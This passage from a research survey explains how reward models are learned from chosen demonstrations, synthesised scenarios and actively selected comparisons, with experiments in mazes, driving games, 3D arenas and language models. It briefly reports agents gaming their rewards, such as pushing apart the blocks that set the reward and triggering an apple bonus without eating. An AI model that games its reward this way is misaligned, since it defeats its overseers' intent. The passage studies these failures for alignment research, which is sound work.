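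Even the gains from choosing are uncertain. The 18-point gain in the maze is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, and the 16-point gain in Swimmer is about 1.2 times. The maze set also included one environment in which the researchers had disabled the agent, so a demonstration there revealed nothing. The adaptive method consistently avoided this environment, while the random method had a 47% chance of spending a tenth of its demonstrations there, which may explain some of the gap in the maze.

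The continuous maze shows the value of varied environments. The agent had to collect three targets in any order, but in the standard environment the expert always took the right one first, then the middle and then the left. Because going right and making progress always coincided, the learned reward favoured that order. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, the reward could penalise the agent for collecting the other two. Tien and colleagues' robot made the same kind of error when it pushed the spoon behind the patient's head. Demonstrations from several mazes removed the preference.

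Learning a reward did not always help. On Swimmer, plain imitation of the expert's actions scored 130 on the test environments and a more elaborate imitation method scored 110, against 69 for the adaptive method. The expert's actions still worked under different gravity and with different body shapes, so inferring a reward first gained nothing. Imitation did far worse than the adaptive method in the maze and on HalfCheetah, where copied actions transferred badly. On Ant, a four-legged robot, all three reward-learning methods scored −86 or lower, below a random policy, while imitation reached about 70. The underlying learning algorithm has known problems with Ant, and better environments did not make up for them.

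The experts in these experiments were trained agents. A person would give less consistent demonstrations and take longer to produce 50 of them. Running five rounds also took between half a day and a full day on one machine, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Two of the same researchers later helped develop a method with a guarantee, described in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). The method measures how sensitive the best policy in each environment is to small changes in the reward weights. The resulting information matrix works much like the Fisher information for comparisons. The algorithm then picks the environment that gives the most information about the most uncertain combinations of weights.

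The algorithm can't initially identify the most informative environments, because the information in an environment depends on the true reward, which it is trying to learn. Villin and colleagues therefore begin by cycling through all the available environments, and choose among them only once the reward estimate is good enough to guide the choice. After that, the bound on the loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations to learn an equally transferable reward than the baselines, which included imitation and the earlier environment-design method. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts almost optimally. The further the expert falls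 short of this, the larger the error bound.

A team that can't rebuild the environment may still be able to choose where a demonstration begins. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a grid of mud, water and lava squares whose rewards are unknown, and a method for selecting the starting square whose demonstration should reveal the most about those rewards. The method needs no new maps, so it could suit a robot that works at one fixed site.

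### Inventing behaviour before the robot tries it

If a robot has to drive into a ditch before anyone can label that as bad, the damage has already happened. Reddy and colleagues addressed this with ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), which first learns a model of the world from recorded behaviour. It then uses that model to generate short sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, a planner uses those predictions to control the robot.

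In each round, the system generates one sequence for each of four acquisition functions. It searches for the sequence that scores highest on that function, with an adjustable penalty for unrealistic behaviour. The examples in this table come from a car-racing game in which the car has to stay on the road.

| Acquisition function | Purpose | Typical behaviour in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest disagreement among the four networks | Get labels that are likely to change the reward model | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
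| Highest predicted reward | Expose bad behaviour that the model scores as good | Drives along the road and takes a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe states | Leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Greatest distance from behaviour already labelled | Cover more kinds of behaviour | Stays still |

A simple navigation task shows why a system might ask the user about behaviour that it already scores highly. An agent starts in the lower left corner of a square and has to reach a goal a little further up and to the right. There is a trap near the upper right corner. From a few demonstrations, the reward model learned to reward moving up and to the right, even well past the goal. The sequences with the highest predicted reward therefore ended in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

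Reddy and colleagues then tested the learned rewards with the agent starting in the upper right corner, so that the trap lay between it and the goal. They compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected cases by running an agent in the original environment, one with an agent that followed the current reward model and the other with an agent that moved at random. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models recognised none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

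That contrast comes largely from the set-up. An agent that starts beside the goal rarely crosses the square to the trap, so the baselines had almost nothing to learn from. ReQueST could generate queries about any position in the square because the researchers let each invented step jump directly to it. They chose the shift in starting position deliberately, and with no shift ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

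A second experiment, on handwritten digits, had a similar design. The baseline was trained only on the digits 5 to 9 and then had to classify 0 to 4. ReQueST generated its own digits with a model that the researchers had trained on all ten. In both tasks, the generator already covered cases that the baselines lacked, so the results show that a user's labels can transfer knowledge of those cases to the reward model. A team whose world model was trained without icy cases would still need another source of them.

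The racing game provides stronger evidence because its training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST still beat both baselines, whose runs showed little variety and seldom included unsafe states. The reward models trained on those runs couldn't reliably distinguish good driving from bad. Removing the search for low-reward behaviour did more damage in this game than removing any other acquisition function. In the navigation task, only the search for disagreement mattered. On the digits, the search for novelty helped at first but later hurt, because it kept producing similar-looking images.

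These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the acquisition functions, because the baselines had no access to the generator. Reddy and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which the baseline drew random samples from the same generator. In the navigation task, these were random positions anywhere in the square. ReQueST clearly beat this baseline in the racing game. In navigation and on the digits, its advantage was that it needed fewer labels. Much of its large advantage in the earlier navigation comparison therefore came from being able to ask about the far corner, which random positions also allow.

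Every user in these experiments was a program that knew the right label, and each result comes from three random seeds. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) acknowledged that the method had worked only in simulated worlds with relatively simple dynamics. It suggested 3D worlds as a next step, and a later study tested the method in one with human raters. ReQueST doesn't enter unsafe states while it learns the reward, but its world model is trained on recorded behaviour, which in these experiments came mostly from random exploration. Exploring at random can be dangerous on a real road.

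Searching for the best sequence takes computing time in every round, so the user has to wait for the next question. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a user who drives inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and is free to go onto the grass or hit other cars. The program then cuts these drives into short clips and pairs them at random, and the user picks the better clip in each pair.

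The user can also give safety as the reason for a choice. In one version, the program records a preference as 1 if the rejected clip was unsafe and as 0.75 if the user simply liked the other clip better, so the reward model learns a larger gap between the clips when safety was the reason. In tests with real users on the racing game and a version with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that letting a person create the cases greatly reduced computing time and sometimes improved driving. Letting users give safety as a reason made the car safer, though it sometimes performed worse. A small team may do better to spend a few minutes playing than to build a search algorithm. But a person will mostly stage failures that come to mind, and an acquisition function is partly meant to find failures people wouldn't think of.

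### Choosing the map and the comparison together

Most reward models use comparisons between two behaviours, but none of the methods so far collects them in an environment built for the purpose. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *CRED*. For a given map, their program draws several sets of reward weights from its belief and plans the best route under each. It then finds the pair of routes whose comparison carries the most mutual information. An outer search varies the map to find the one whose best pair is most informative.

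Alice could use this to find the ten-square detour without working it out by hand. Sets of weights that differ on ice would produce different routes only where the detour is neither very short nor very long, and the outer search would move the ice until the routes differed.

The researchers simulated ten users in each of three tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table and delivering food through a street network. CRED's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the learned and the true reward, was 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively. They also ran versions that drew maps at random, giving each as many maps as the search had examined. CRED beat all of these except one, which combined random maps with random routes and was competitive in the delivery task.

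Tung and colleagues then tested that version on people. Each of 25 participants answered six comparisons per task with each method. In the delivery task, the median correlation was 0.78 with CRED and 0.57 with random maps and routes. In the table task, it was 0.97 against 0.75, although that difference was not statistically significant. Participants also rated CRED's comparisons easier, with a median of 6 out of 7 against 4.5. The random routes didn't have to reach the goal, which gave them varied features but made them hard for people to interpret. The earlier test could not reveal this problem because a simulated user computes a route's reward whether or not the route reaches the goal.

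The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, rather than asking for their own tastes, so that there was a true reward to compare with. The human test varied the maps and routes together, so it doesn't show how much well-chosen maps alone helped people.

Searching over maps and routes is slow, but in simple settings a formula can replace part of the search. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) represents a user's taste as a point in a space of possible items, where the user prefers items closer to that point. The best comparison is then between two items at equal distances on opposite sides of the current estimate, along the direction in which the estimate is least certain. The distance should be moderate, because people answer unreliably when two items are almost identical or have nothing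 in common.

If the items have to come from a fixed collection, replacing each ideal item with its nearest neighbour can ruin the comparison, because the two substitutes may no longer differ in the direction that matters. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore searched for good pairs instead of good single items. A team searching its logs for something close to an ideal comparison faces the same problem, and the logs may not contain two routes over the same icy path.

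### What stood in for passive data

None of these experiments compared proposed scenarios with cases from real deployment logs. Each used a substitute for the logs, and the choice of substitute affects how far the results apply to a labelling budget.

| Method | Substitute for passive data | Source of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted Reward Design | Random roads, or the most difficult ones | Simulated designers, then 14 experts |
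| Environment design with demonstrations | One fixed environment, or random ones | Trained agents and computed policies |
| ReQueST | Runs of an agent in the training environment | Simulated users |
| CRED | Runs in one environment, or random maps | Simulated users, then 25 participants |

Random environments are more like random scenarios from a generator than random cases from a log, so they can be a much stronger baseline than a log. Lava blocks the short route 200 times as often in Alice's random maps as on her robot's real trips. A method that beats random maps might therefore beat her logs by a wider margin, and one that does no better than random maps might still beat her logs. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, choosing environments gave no gain over generating them at random, but this isn't evidence against generated scenarios, because the variety in the randomly generated environments was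 valuable.

A single fixed environment has the opposite problem, because it offers too little variety. A fleet of delivery robots meets many streets, surfaces and kinds of weather, so its logs vary far more than 50 demonstrations in one maze. The runs that Reddy and colleagues used come closest to passive data, because an agent produced them while acting. But they all began from a limited set of starting conditions, and in the navigation task the researchers had placed the danger where those runs would miss it.

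He and Dragan mention that their development set could consist of all the situations in a driving dataset covering several million miles. The same acquisition function would then search real logs, which would bring the comparison closer to practice. Their experiment used generated roads, so it does not show how many of the useful cases such a dataset already contains.

The tests also favoured generated cases. All of these studies measured the learned reward mainly in simulated situations, usually from the same simulator that had produced the questions. Any difference between simulated and real ice would have affected the training and test cases alike, so it would not have put the proposed scenarios at a disadvantage. Real logs record the ice that the robot will drive on, and a fair comparison would have to test both reward models on that ice.

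## Checking that chosen cases beat random ones

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did as well as chosen ones, so a team can't assume that an acquisition function helps. To test this fairly, the team trains one reward model on chosen cases and another on random cases, keeping the budget, judges and training method the same. It then compares the two models' regret on cases that neither trained on.

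The budget should count money as well as judgements. Suppose a random map costs Alice 5 dollars, including the judgement, and a proposed map costs 20 dollars because of the search. Alice then saves money with proposed maps only if she reaches the same regret with fewer than a quarter as many judgements. Whether this is possible depends on the problem, and learning theory has examples at both extremes.

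### When choosing saves the most

Choosing cases reduces the number of judgements needed most when the goal is to find a single threshold. Suppose people accept a short detour to avoid ice but would rather cross the ice than take a long one, and Alice wants to know where they switch. Her simulator makes detours of 1 to 1,000 squares, all equally common, and everyone answers consistently. After n random maps, she knows that the switch lies between the longest detour people accepted and the shortest one they refused. This gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so she needs roughly 1/e judgements to get at most a fraction e of maps wrong. If she instead asks about the middle of the gap each time, every answer halves it, and she needs only log₂(1/e) judgements. For e = 0.001, that is about 10 judgements instead of about 1,000.

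Dasgupta starts from the same kind of threshold in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. The learner picks its questions from a pool, so it still needs about 1,000 maps but judgements on only 10 of them.

People are less consistent than this, and under Bradley and Terry's choice formula the saving shrinks to a constant factor. Suppose crossing the ice has a true penalty of 10 points and each square of detour loses 0.2 points. A 50-square detour also loses 10 points, so people split evenly between the two routes, and each judgement provides 0.25 units of information about the ice weight. On random maps with detours of 0 to 100 squares, most answers are predictable and the average judgement provides only 0.05 units. Using the 50-square map every time therefore takes a fifth as many judgements. If the random maps have detours of 40 to 60 squares, the average is 0.19 units, and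 using the 50-square map saves only about a quarter of the judgements.

The saving depends on how predictable the answers are. Even a perfect reward model would mispredict about 7% of answers on the wide range of maps and 28% on the narrow one. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error*, proved a more general version of this relationship for a method that starts with random cases and then samples near the boundary between the two answers. In the long run, its saving over random sampling is within a small constant factor of 1 divided by the lowest error rate the model can reach. When that error rate is low, random sampling wastes many judgements on cases the model already predicts confidently. In their experiments, the measured saving and the inverse of the error rate had a correlation of 0.79.

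### When choosing can't help

Dasgupta also describes problems where no method of choosing cases helps. The cases lie on a circle and all have the same answer, except perhaps on one small arc containing a fraction e of them. The arc could be in any of 1/e non-overlapping places. Asking about one place doesn't help locate the arc among the others, so an even chance of finding it takes questions in about half of the places. If Alice's simulator has 1,000 equally common types of terrain and one is dangerous, with no hint as to which, she will need around 500 questions on average, however she picks them.

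Choosing questions becomes useful again once the first bad case has been found. If i is the share of cases with the rarer answer, it takes about 1/i random questions to find one, and then on the order of log(1/e) chosen questions to locate the edges of the arc. For an arc that covers 1% of the circle, that means about 100 questions to find it and a few dozen more to locate both ends to within one case in 10,000. Random questions alone would take on the order of 10,000. An acquisition function can therefore map out a known kind of failure with few questions, but it doesn't help find the first example unless other cases contain a clue.

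Dasgupta shows how much such a clue helps by adding a small share of a second type of case, whose answers reveal roughly where the arc is. The search then takes only a logarithmic number of judgements, if the pool is large enough to include these helpful cases. If one case in a million is helpful, the pool needs about a million cases. A generator that can build a helpful case directly doesn't need such a large pool.

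Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argue in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* that these pessimistic results combine two tasks: finding a good rule and proving that it is good. A learner can start by assuming there is no bad arc. If that is right, it makes no errors even with no judgements. If there is a bad arc, the number of questions needed to hit it depends on the arc's size and does not grow as the learner aims for higher accuracy. They prove that, for a broad range of problems, choosing cases eventually needs fewer judgements than sampling them at random. But confirming that no bad arc of size e remains still takes on the order of 1/e judgements.

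So Alice may get a good reward model from a few dozen chosen maps without knowing that it is good. By the rule of three, she would still need about 3,000 judged random trips without an error to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. The chosen maps can't serve as that sample because their failure rate depends on how she chose them.

Building cases from scratch also has limits. It can help with finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. An algorithm that can ask about any string learns to predict their behavior in a reasonable time, while learning from random strings alone is as hard as some problems in cryptography. But Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, if sufficiently secure one-way functions exist, constructed examples make logical formulas in two standard forms efficiently predictable only if random examples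 are already enough.

The argument relies on digital signatures. The random examples can carry valid signatures, but the learner can't forge new ones, so every case it invents gets the answer "no". This result concerns computing time rather than the number of judgements. A similar problem could still arise in practice if people rejected every generated road as unrealistic, because the learner would then learn nothing about the reward from their answers.

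### A mixed record in games and robotics

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test with neural networks. Agents learned eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Three reward models predicted which clip in each pair a person would prefer. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the three predictions varied most.

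When the researchers replaced these pairs with random ones, they found that choosing the pairs had made performance worse in some tasks. They called their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe the same results as an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks. Ibarz and colleagues left the selection step out of their later work on Atari.

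Christiano and colleagues also found that asking all the questions at the start of training clearly hurt performance, much as freezing the reward model did for Ibarz and colleagues. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on forever. A comparison of chosen and random cases therefore has to collect both on the same schedule.

The possible savings were also small. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 judgements on an Atari game cost about 36 dollars, while the computing cost about 25 dollars. Halving the number of judgements would have saved 18 dollars, minus the cost of any extra computing.

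In the Oxford master's thesis *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) tested seven possible explanations for these mixed results. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers. The first five tests used CartPole, a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model doesn't restart after new answers | Retrain it from scratch each time | Fewer labels needed, but for random pairs too |
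| Batches are too large | Choose one pair at a time instead of ten | Fewer labels needed |
| The acquisition function is wrong | Try four of them | No significant difference from random |
| The method of estimating uncertainty is wrong | Try two of them | No significant difference from random |
| The uncertainty estimates are poor | Fill half the pool with copies of one pair | Random choice did much worse, active choice did not |
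| The reward is too easy to learn | Compare an easy map with a harder one | Choosing helped only on the harder map |
| Informative behaviour is too rare | Use a map where it is rare | Choosing still helped |

CartPole needed only about 30 labels. Clarke expected uncertainty estimates to be poor until the reward model had about 50, so the task was solved before choosing cases could help.

The last two tests used maps of 4 × 4 squares. On the easy map, the agent had to reach a fixed goal, and 17% of clips of random movement earned the goal reward. Random pairs worked well there, although Clarke ran this test only once. The harder map had a lava square near the goal. About 1% of clips earned the goal reward, 4% ended in lava and 95% did neither. In pairs drawn at random, exactly one clip reaches the goal about 28% of the time on the easy map, but only 2% on the lava map.

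On the lava map, choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random, but the experiment used just three random seeds. Clarke also shortened the clips to a single step, so the rarity of informative clips was not the only difference. One acquisition function did significantly worse than another on this map, although all four had performed alike on CartPole.

Clarke concluded that choosing cases helps when the reward takes many labels to learn and the pool contains some informative behaviour, but not much. In the racing game Enduro, a car driven at random almost never overtakes another, so a pool of clips of random driving contains little or nothing useful for either method to pick.

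### From no gain to a tenfold saving in language models

Gleave and Irving wanted to reduce the time people spend labelling data. They estimated that one person working full-time would need more than four years to make 100,000 careful comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each. They trained reward models on an existing collection of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The algorithm repeatedly looked at 16 comparisons with their answers hidden and chose one to reveal, up to a total of 4,096.

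Over five training runs, none of the three acquisition functions tested was significantly more accurate than random choice. The first picked the comparison for which the model's prediction was least certain, and the second picked the one for which predictions varied most across an ensemble of models. The third picked a member of the ensemble at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

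To find out why, the researchers replaced the people with a model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the exact probability of each answer, so they could check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were furthest off. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's probabilities were right on average, but its disagreement poorly predicted where more data would help. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model.

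Noise in the answers may also have limited the saving. The least-confident rule tends to pick pairs on which people disagree, and more data can't make those answers predictable. Even with all the training data, reward models of the size used in the test predicted only about 62% of held-out human choices. By Mussmann and Liang's rule, choosing pairs helps little when the error rate is that high, even with perfect uncertainty estimates.

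Two years later, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported a large saving in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. For each question, the small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and an algorithm picked two for comparison. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro stood in for the human judge. The researchers tested four ways of picking the two answers.

| Method | How it picks two answers |
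|---|---|
| Passive | Takes two answers at random |
| Boltzmann | Favours answers with a high predicted reward |
| Infomax | Takes the pair on which ten reward models disagree most |
| Double Thompson sampling | Takes the favourite answers of two randomly picked reward models |

Dwaracherla and colleagues measured success by using the learned reward to pick the best of 100 new answers, then counting how often the simulated judge preferred that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 passive questions with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it kept selecting questions about differences between answers that were already unlikely to be the best. Boltzmann, which doesn't estimate uncertainty, also did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

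A shared pre-trained model can't fully explain Gleave and Irving's result, because the ten reward models in this study also had a common base, which training left unchanged. However, the researchers gave each model different random starting weights and penalised it for moving far from them, which kept the models' predictions diverse.

The two studies also measured different things. Gleave and Irving tested accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether the reward model could find the best of 100 answers. Two answers picked at random from 100 are both in the top ten only 0.9% of the time, so passive questions rarely compare the answers that mattered most in this second test. Learning to rank the top ten would have added little to Gleave and Irving's accuracy score. A team should therefore run its own comparison on the task its reward model will do.

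Tests from 2026 haven't settled the question. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, again with a simulated judge. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match a standard offline method that used 200,000. In the offline method, the original model writes all the answers, and training starts only after all the judgements are collected. The two main differences are that the new method updates the model after every batch of 64 judgements and chooses which answers to compare.

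Their study included a fairer baseline that used the same continuous updates but picked two of 16 answers at random. The full method picked the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most. The researchers conclude that updating and choosing each bring very large gains, but the tenfold figure combines both gains. Their forecast of a 1,000-fold saving also combines them, and it comes from extending fitted curves to a billion offline judgements, 5,000 times as many as they collected.

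One of their examples shows how choosing which answers to compare can help. The task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where any preference is mostly about style. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral", where the judge has to decide which is right.

Oh and colleagues, who found no consistent gain, also updated their models throughout training, but they used a very different selection rule. They first selected the questions on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. A large gap means that the model already predicts the preference confidently, so the judgement is surprising only if the model is wrong. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for disagreement. The negative result may therefore reflect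 this rule more than a general weakness of choosing cases.

In their experiments, selection did help preserve the models' general abilities. Some runs on random pairs badly damaged the smallest Gemma model. Its average score on standard tests fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, with wide variation between runs. With chosen pairs, it changed by less than half a point with either judge. The effect was much smaller for the other models. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, random pairs led to higher win rates, meaning the judge preferred the new answers more often, but chosen pairs better preserved general abilities. Win rates alone would not show this benefit.

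Studies that select from already labeled data address a different question. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* found that its selected subsets gave better results than the full dataset in 88% of cases. Such selection can make training cheaper and filter out unhelpful examples, but it doesn't reduce labeling costs because all the data has already been labeled.

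### Why the results differ

Some of the variation may come from how many candidates the algorithm had to choose from.

| Study | Candidate pairs per question | Chosen pairs compared with random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 10 | Better in about three quarters of tasks, worse in some |
| Clarke | 10 | Same on CartPole, better on the lava map |
| Gleave and Irving | 16 | No significant difference |
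| Asghari and colleagues | 120 | Better, by an amount that the tenfold figure doesn't isolate |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 4,950 | About a tenth as many questions |

Choosing one pair from a pool of N can make informative pairs at most N times as common as under random selection. If 1% of pairs are informative, a pool of 10 independent pairs contains at least one about 10% of the time, a pool of 16 about 15%, and a pool of 120 about 70%. The studies differ in many other ways, so five results don't prove that a larger pool would have improved the weaker ones. But a team that sees no gain from a pool of 10 should try a larger one before it gives up on selection.

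A larger pool also contains more outliers. Suppose 1% of Alice's maps are broken, with the robot starting inside a wall. Her reward models have never trained on such a map, so their predictions may disagree more on it than on any normal map. If broken maps always get the highest score, Alice will waste 10% of her questions on them when the pool has 10 maps and 63% when it has 100, compared with 1% if she chooses maps at random. She can detect this problem by checking the first 50 or so maps that the algorithm picks, and she can remove broken maps before the algorithm scores the rest.

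Duplicates have the opposite effect and make random choice look worse. In Clarke's test with copied pairs, half the pool was identical, so about half of the randomly chosen questions were about that one pair. Robot logs can be nearly as repetitive if a robot drives the same street every morning. When most of the gain comes from avoiding repeats, removing near-duplicates and then choosing at random may achieve much of it without an acquisition function. A fair baseline should therefore remove near-duplicates before choosing at random.

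Choosing cases in batches can bring the repeats back. If a ten-square detour is the most informative map, the ten highest-scoring maps may all have detours of nine to eleven squares. The first answer makes the other nine less useful, but the algorithm has already picked them. Clarke cites an image-recognition experiment in which choosing just five images at a time did worse than choosing at random. Choosing one case at a time avoids this but requires retraining the reward model after every answer. In both studies with simulated judges by Asghari, Dwaracherla and colleagues, the algorithm took one pair from each of 32 or 64 different questions, which kept the batch varied with little extra work.

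A team can also check its uncertainty estimates before running a full trial. Alice could ask several people to judge each of 200 random maps, and see whether her reward model makes its largest errors where the ensemble disagrees most. With 200 maps, the standard error of the rank correlation between disagreement and error is about 0.07, so she could distinguish a correlation of 0.36, Gleave and Irving's best figure, from zero. A correlation near zero would mean that the acquisition function selects maps almost at random but takes more work than random sampling. The judgements could also serve as the first part of the random baseline.

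The full trial needs enough repeats because training results vary a lot from run to run. Clarke averaged the first CartPole comparison over 40 runs to reduce the error to a usable level. An untrained reward model is also a useful baseline. Clarke spent a week on Acrobot, another simple control task, before discovering that agents sometimes solved it with a randomly initialised reward model. The differences between chosen and random questions on that task were therefore meaningless, and Clarke discarded the results.

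## Getting reliable judgements on artificial scenarios

In most experiments so far, the judge was a program that knew the true reward, so it answered questions about a bizarre map as accurately as questions about an ordinary street. People are less accurate on bizarre cases, which is why the early handwriting system that Settles recounts failed.

### A blur between a 5 and a 7

The algorithm in that system looks for the boundary between two categories. In its central step, described in Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, it takes one example from each side and queries the point halfway between them. The answer shows which half contains the boundary, and the next query is the midpoint of that half. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two examples.

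This worked very well when a program gave the answers. The targets were randomly generated neural networks, some with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units. The algorithm learned to imitate such a network with 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while standard training ran for 150 hours and fitted only 90% of its training examples.

Lang and Baum (1992) then tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the algorithm typically showed people a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that their answers were very inconsistent. Psychologists had found that people are generally inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

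The search had two problems. It closed in on the boundary, where people are least sure of their answers. It also produced images unlike those people normally see, because the midpoint between two images usually isn't a picture of anything.

As a reward-learning algorithm learns more, people's answers to its best questions can also get closer to random. Suppose Alice knows only that the penalty for crossing an icy square is either 0 or 4 points, and she asks people to choose between crossing it and taking a ten-square detour, which loses 2 points. Under Bradley and Terry's formula, a person picks the better route 88% of the time, and each answer provides 0.47 bits of information about the penalty. Later she has narrowed the penalty to either 1.8 or 2.2 points. The same question is still a good choice, but people now pick the better route only 55% of the time, and each answer provides 0.007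 bits.

Alice could widen the gap by making everything bigger. With ten icy squares on the short route and a 100-square detour, the difference is 2 points again and the formula predicts 88% correct answers. Information per comparison grows with the difference between the options, so an algorithm that relies on the formula will also tend to choose extreme scenarios. People probably can't weigh ten squares of ice against a 100-square detour that precisely.

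Errors near the boundary are not always serious. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) showed in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* that an algorithm can still learn some kinds of categories when answers near the boundary may be wrong, and pointed out that typical cases don't come from that region. In reward learning, a robot that picks the worse of two nearly equal routes loses almost nothing. But people also give wrong answers when they can't make out the scene, and those mistakes can concern something important.

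### Human judges in a learned 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe in detail what such judgements involve. They tested ReQueST, which generates behaviour in a learned world model, with paid contractors instead of simulated users. The agent has to collect three apples in a 3D arena. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge.

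The contractors first explored the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but not fall off. A world model trained on their runs then generated 50-frame video clips. For each clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve of how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The first clips showed random movement. The program optimised later ones to have a very high or very low predicted reward.

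| Task | Amount | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena to train the world model | 15,000 runs | 160 |
| Sketching rewards for random clips | 500 sketches | 8 |
| Sketching rewards for optimised clips | 200 sketches | 2 |

The generator accounted for 94% of the human time. Training the world model also took about two weeks on eight GPUs for each of six versions of the arena. The agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 sketches, so the judgements were not the bottleneck. Rahtz and colleagues report about 90 seconds per sketch, although 700 sketches in ten hours is 51 seconds each.

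The finished agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell off the edge in about half of its test episodes. Standard reinforcement learning, which received the true reward, learned to collect all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times during training. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring. Removing the runs with falls from the world model's training data did not significantly change the final agent's safety.

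In another version, the agent received its reward through the distance between two red blocks, which it was not supposed to touch. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and it barely collected apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task.

The type of judgement mattered a lot. When contractors labelled moments as good, neutral or unsafe, as in the original ReQueST experiments, the agent barely managed to collect one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the labels included very few examples of success. A sketch also rewards approaching an apple, which is much more common than eating one.

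These results show that people can supply usable judgements on generated 3D scenes. They don't show that the optimised clips were better than random ones, because the study had no baseline with the same number of random clips. The researchers also supplemented the learned reward with a hand-written bonus for eating an apple. The program detected eating by a rise and then a sudden drop in predicted reward, so the agent sometimes triggered the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning away.

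The clips were hard to judge. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw a score of 0 if a clip was too blurry to follow. But 0 was also the score for a clear view with no apple in it, so the reward model could not distinguish the two cases. In the finished system, predicted rewards fluctuated as apples shimmered, which the researchers attributed mainly to the world model.

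The work was also extremely monotonous, and in one round, lag in the interface gave contractors mild motion sickness. The researchers recommend good pay, as many breaks as people need and, ideally, spreading the work over more people. To find careless sketches, they trained a small reward model on all the sketches, reviewed the ones it fitted worst, corrected any mistakes and repeated. A team that copies this method should look at each sketch before changing it, because a correct judgement on a rare edge case can also fit badly and may be the most valuable one in the dataset.

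### Letting people say they can't tell

The simplest remedy is to let people answer "I don't know". Suppose people can't make out 40% of Alice's generated maps and answer wrongly on 10% of the rest. If they have to guess on the unreadable maps, 26% of all answers are wrong. Near indifference, an answer with that error rate carries about 23% as much information as an error-free one. If people can answer "I don't know" on the unreadable maps, the average per question rises to 38%, even counting those answers as zero, so the same number of questions provides two thirds more information.

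Angluin and colleagues studied, in theory, a learner that may get "I don't know" as the answer for a limited set of cases, which an adversary chooses to be as unhelpful as possible. They gave efficient algorithms for several types of logical formula. In one version of the problem, the final rule can classify the "I don't know" cases either way, which is reasonable when, for example, a person can't say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7.

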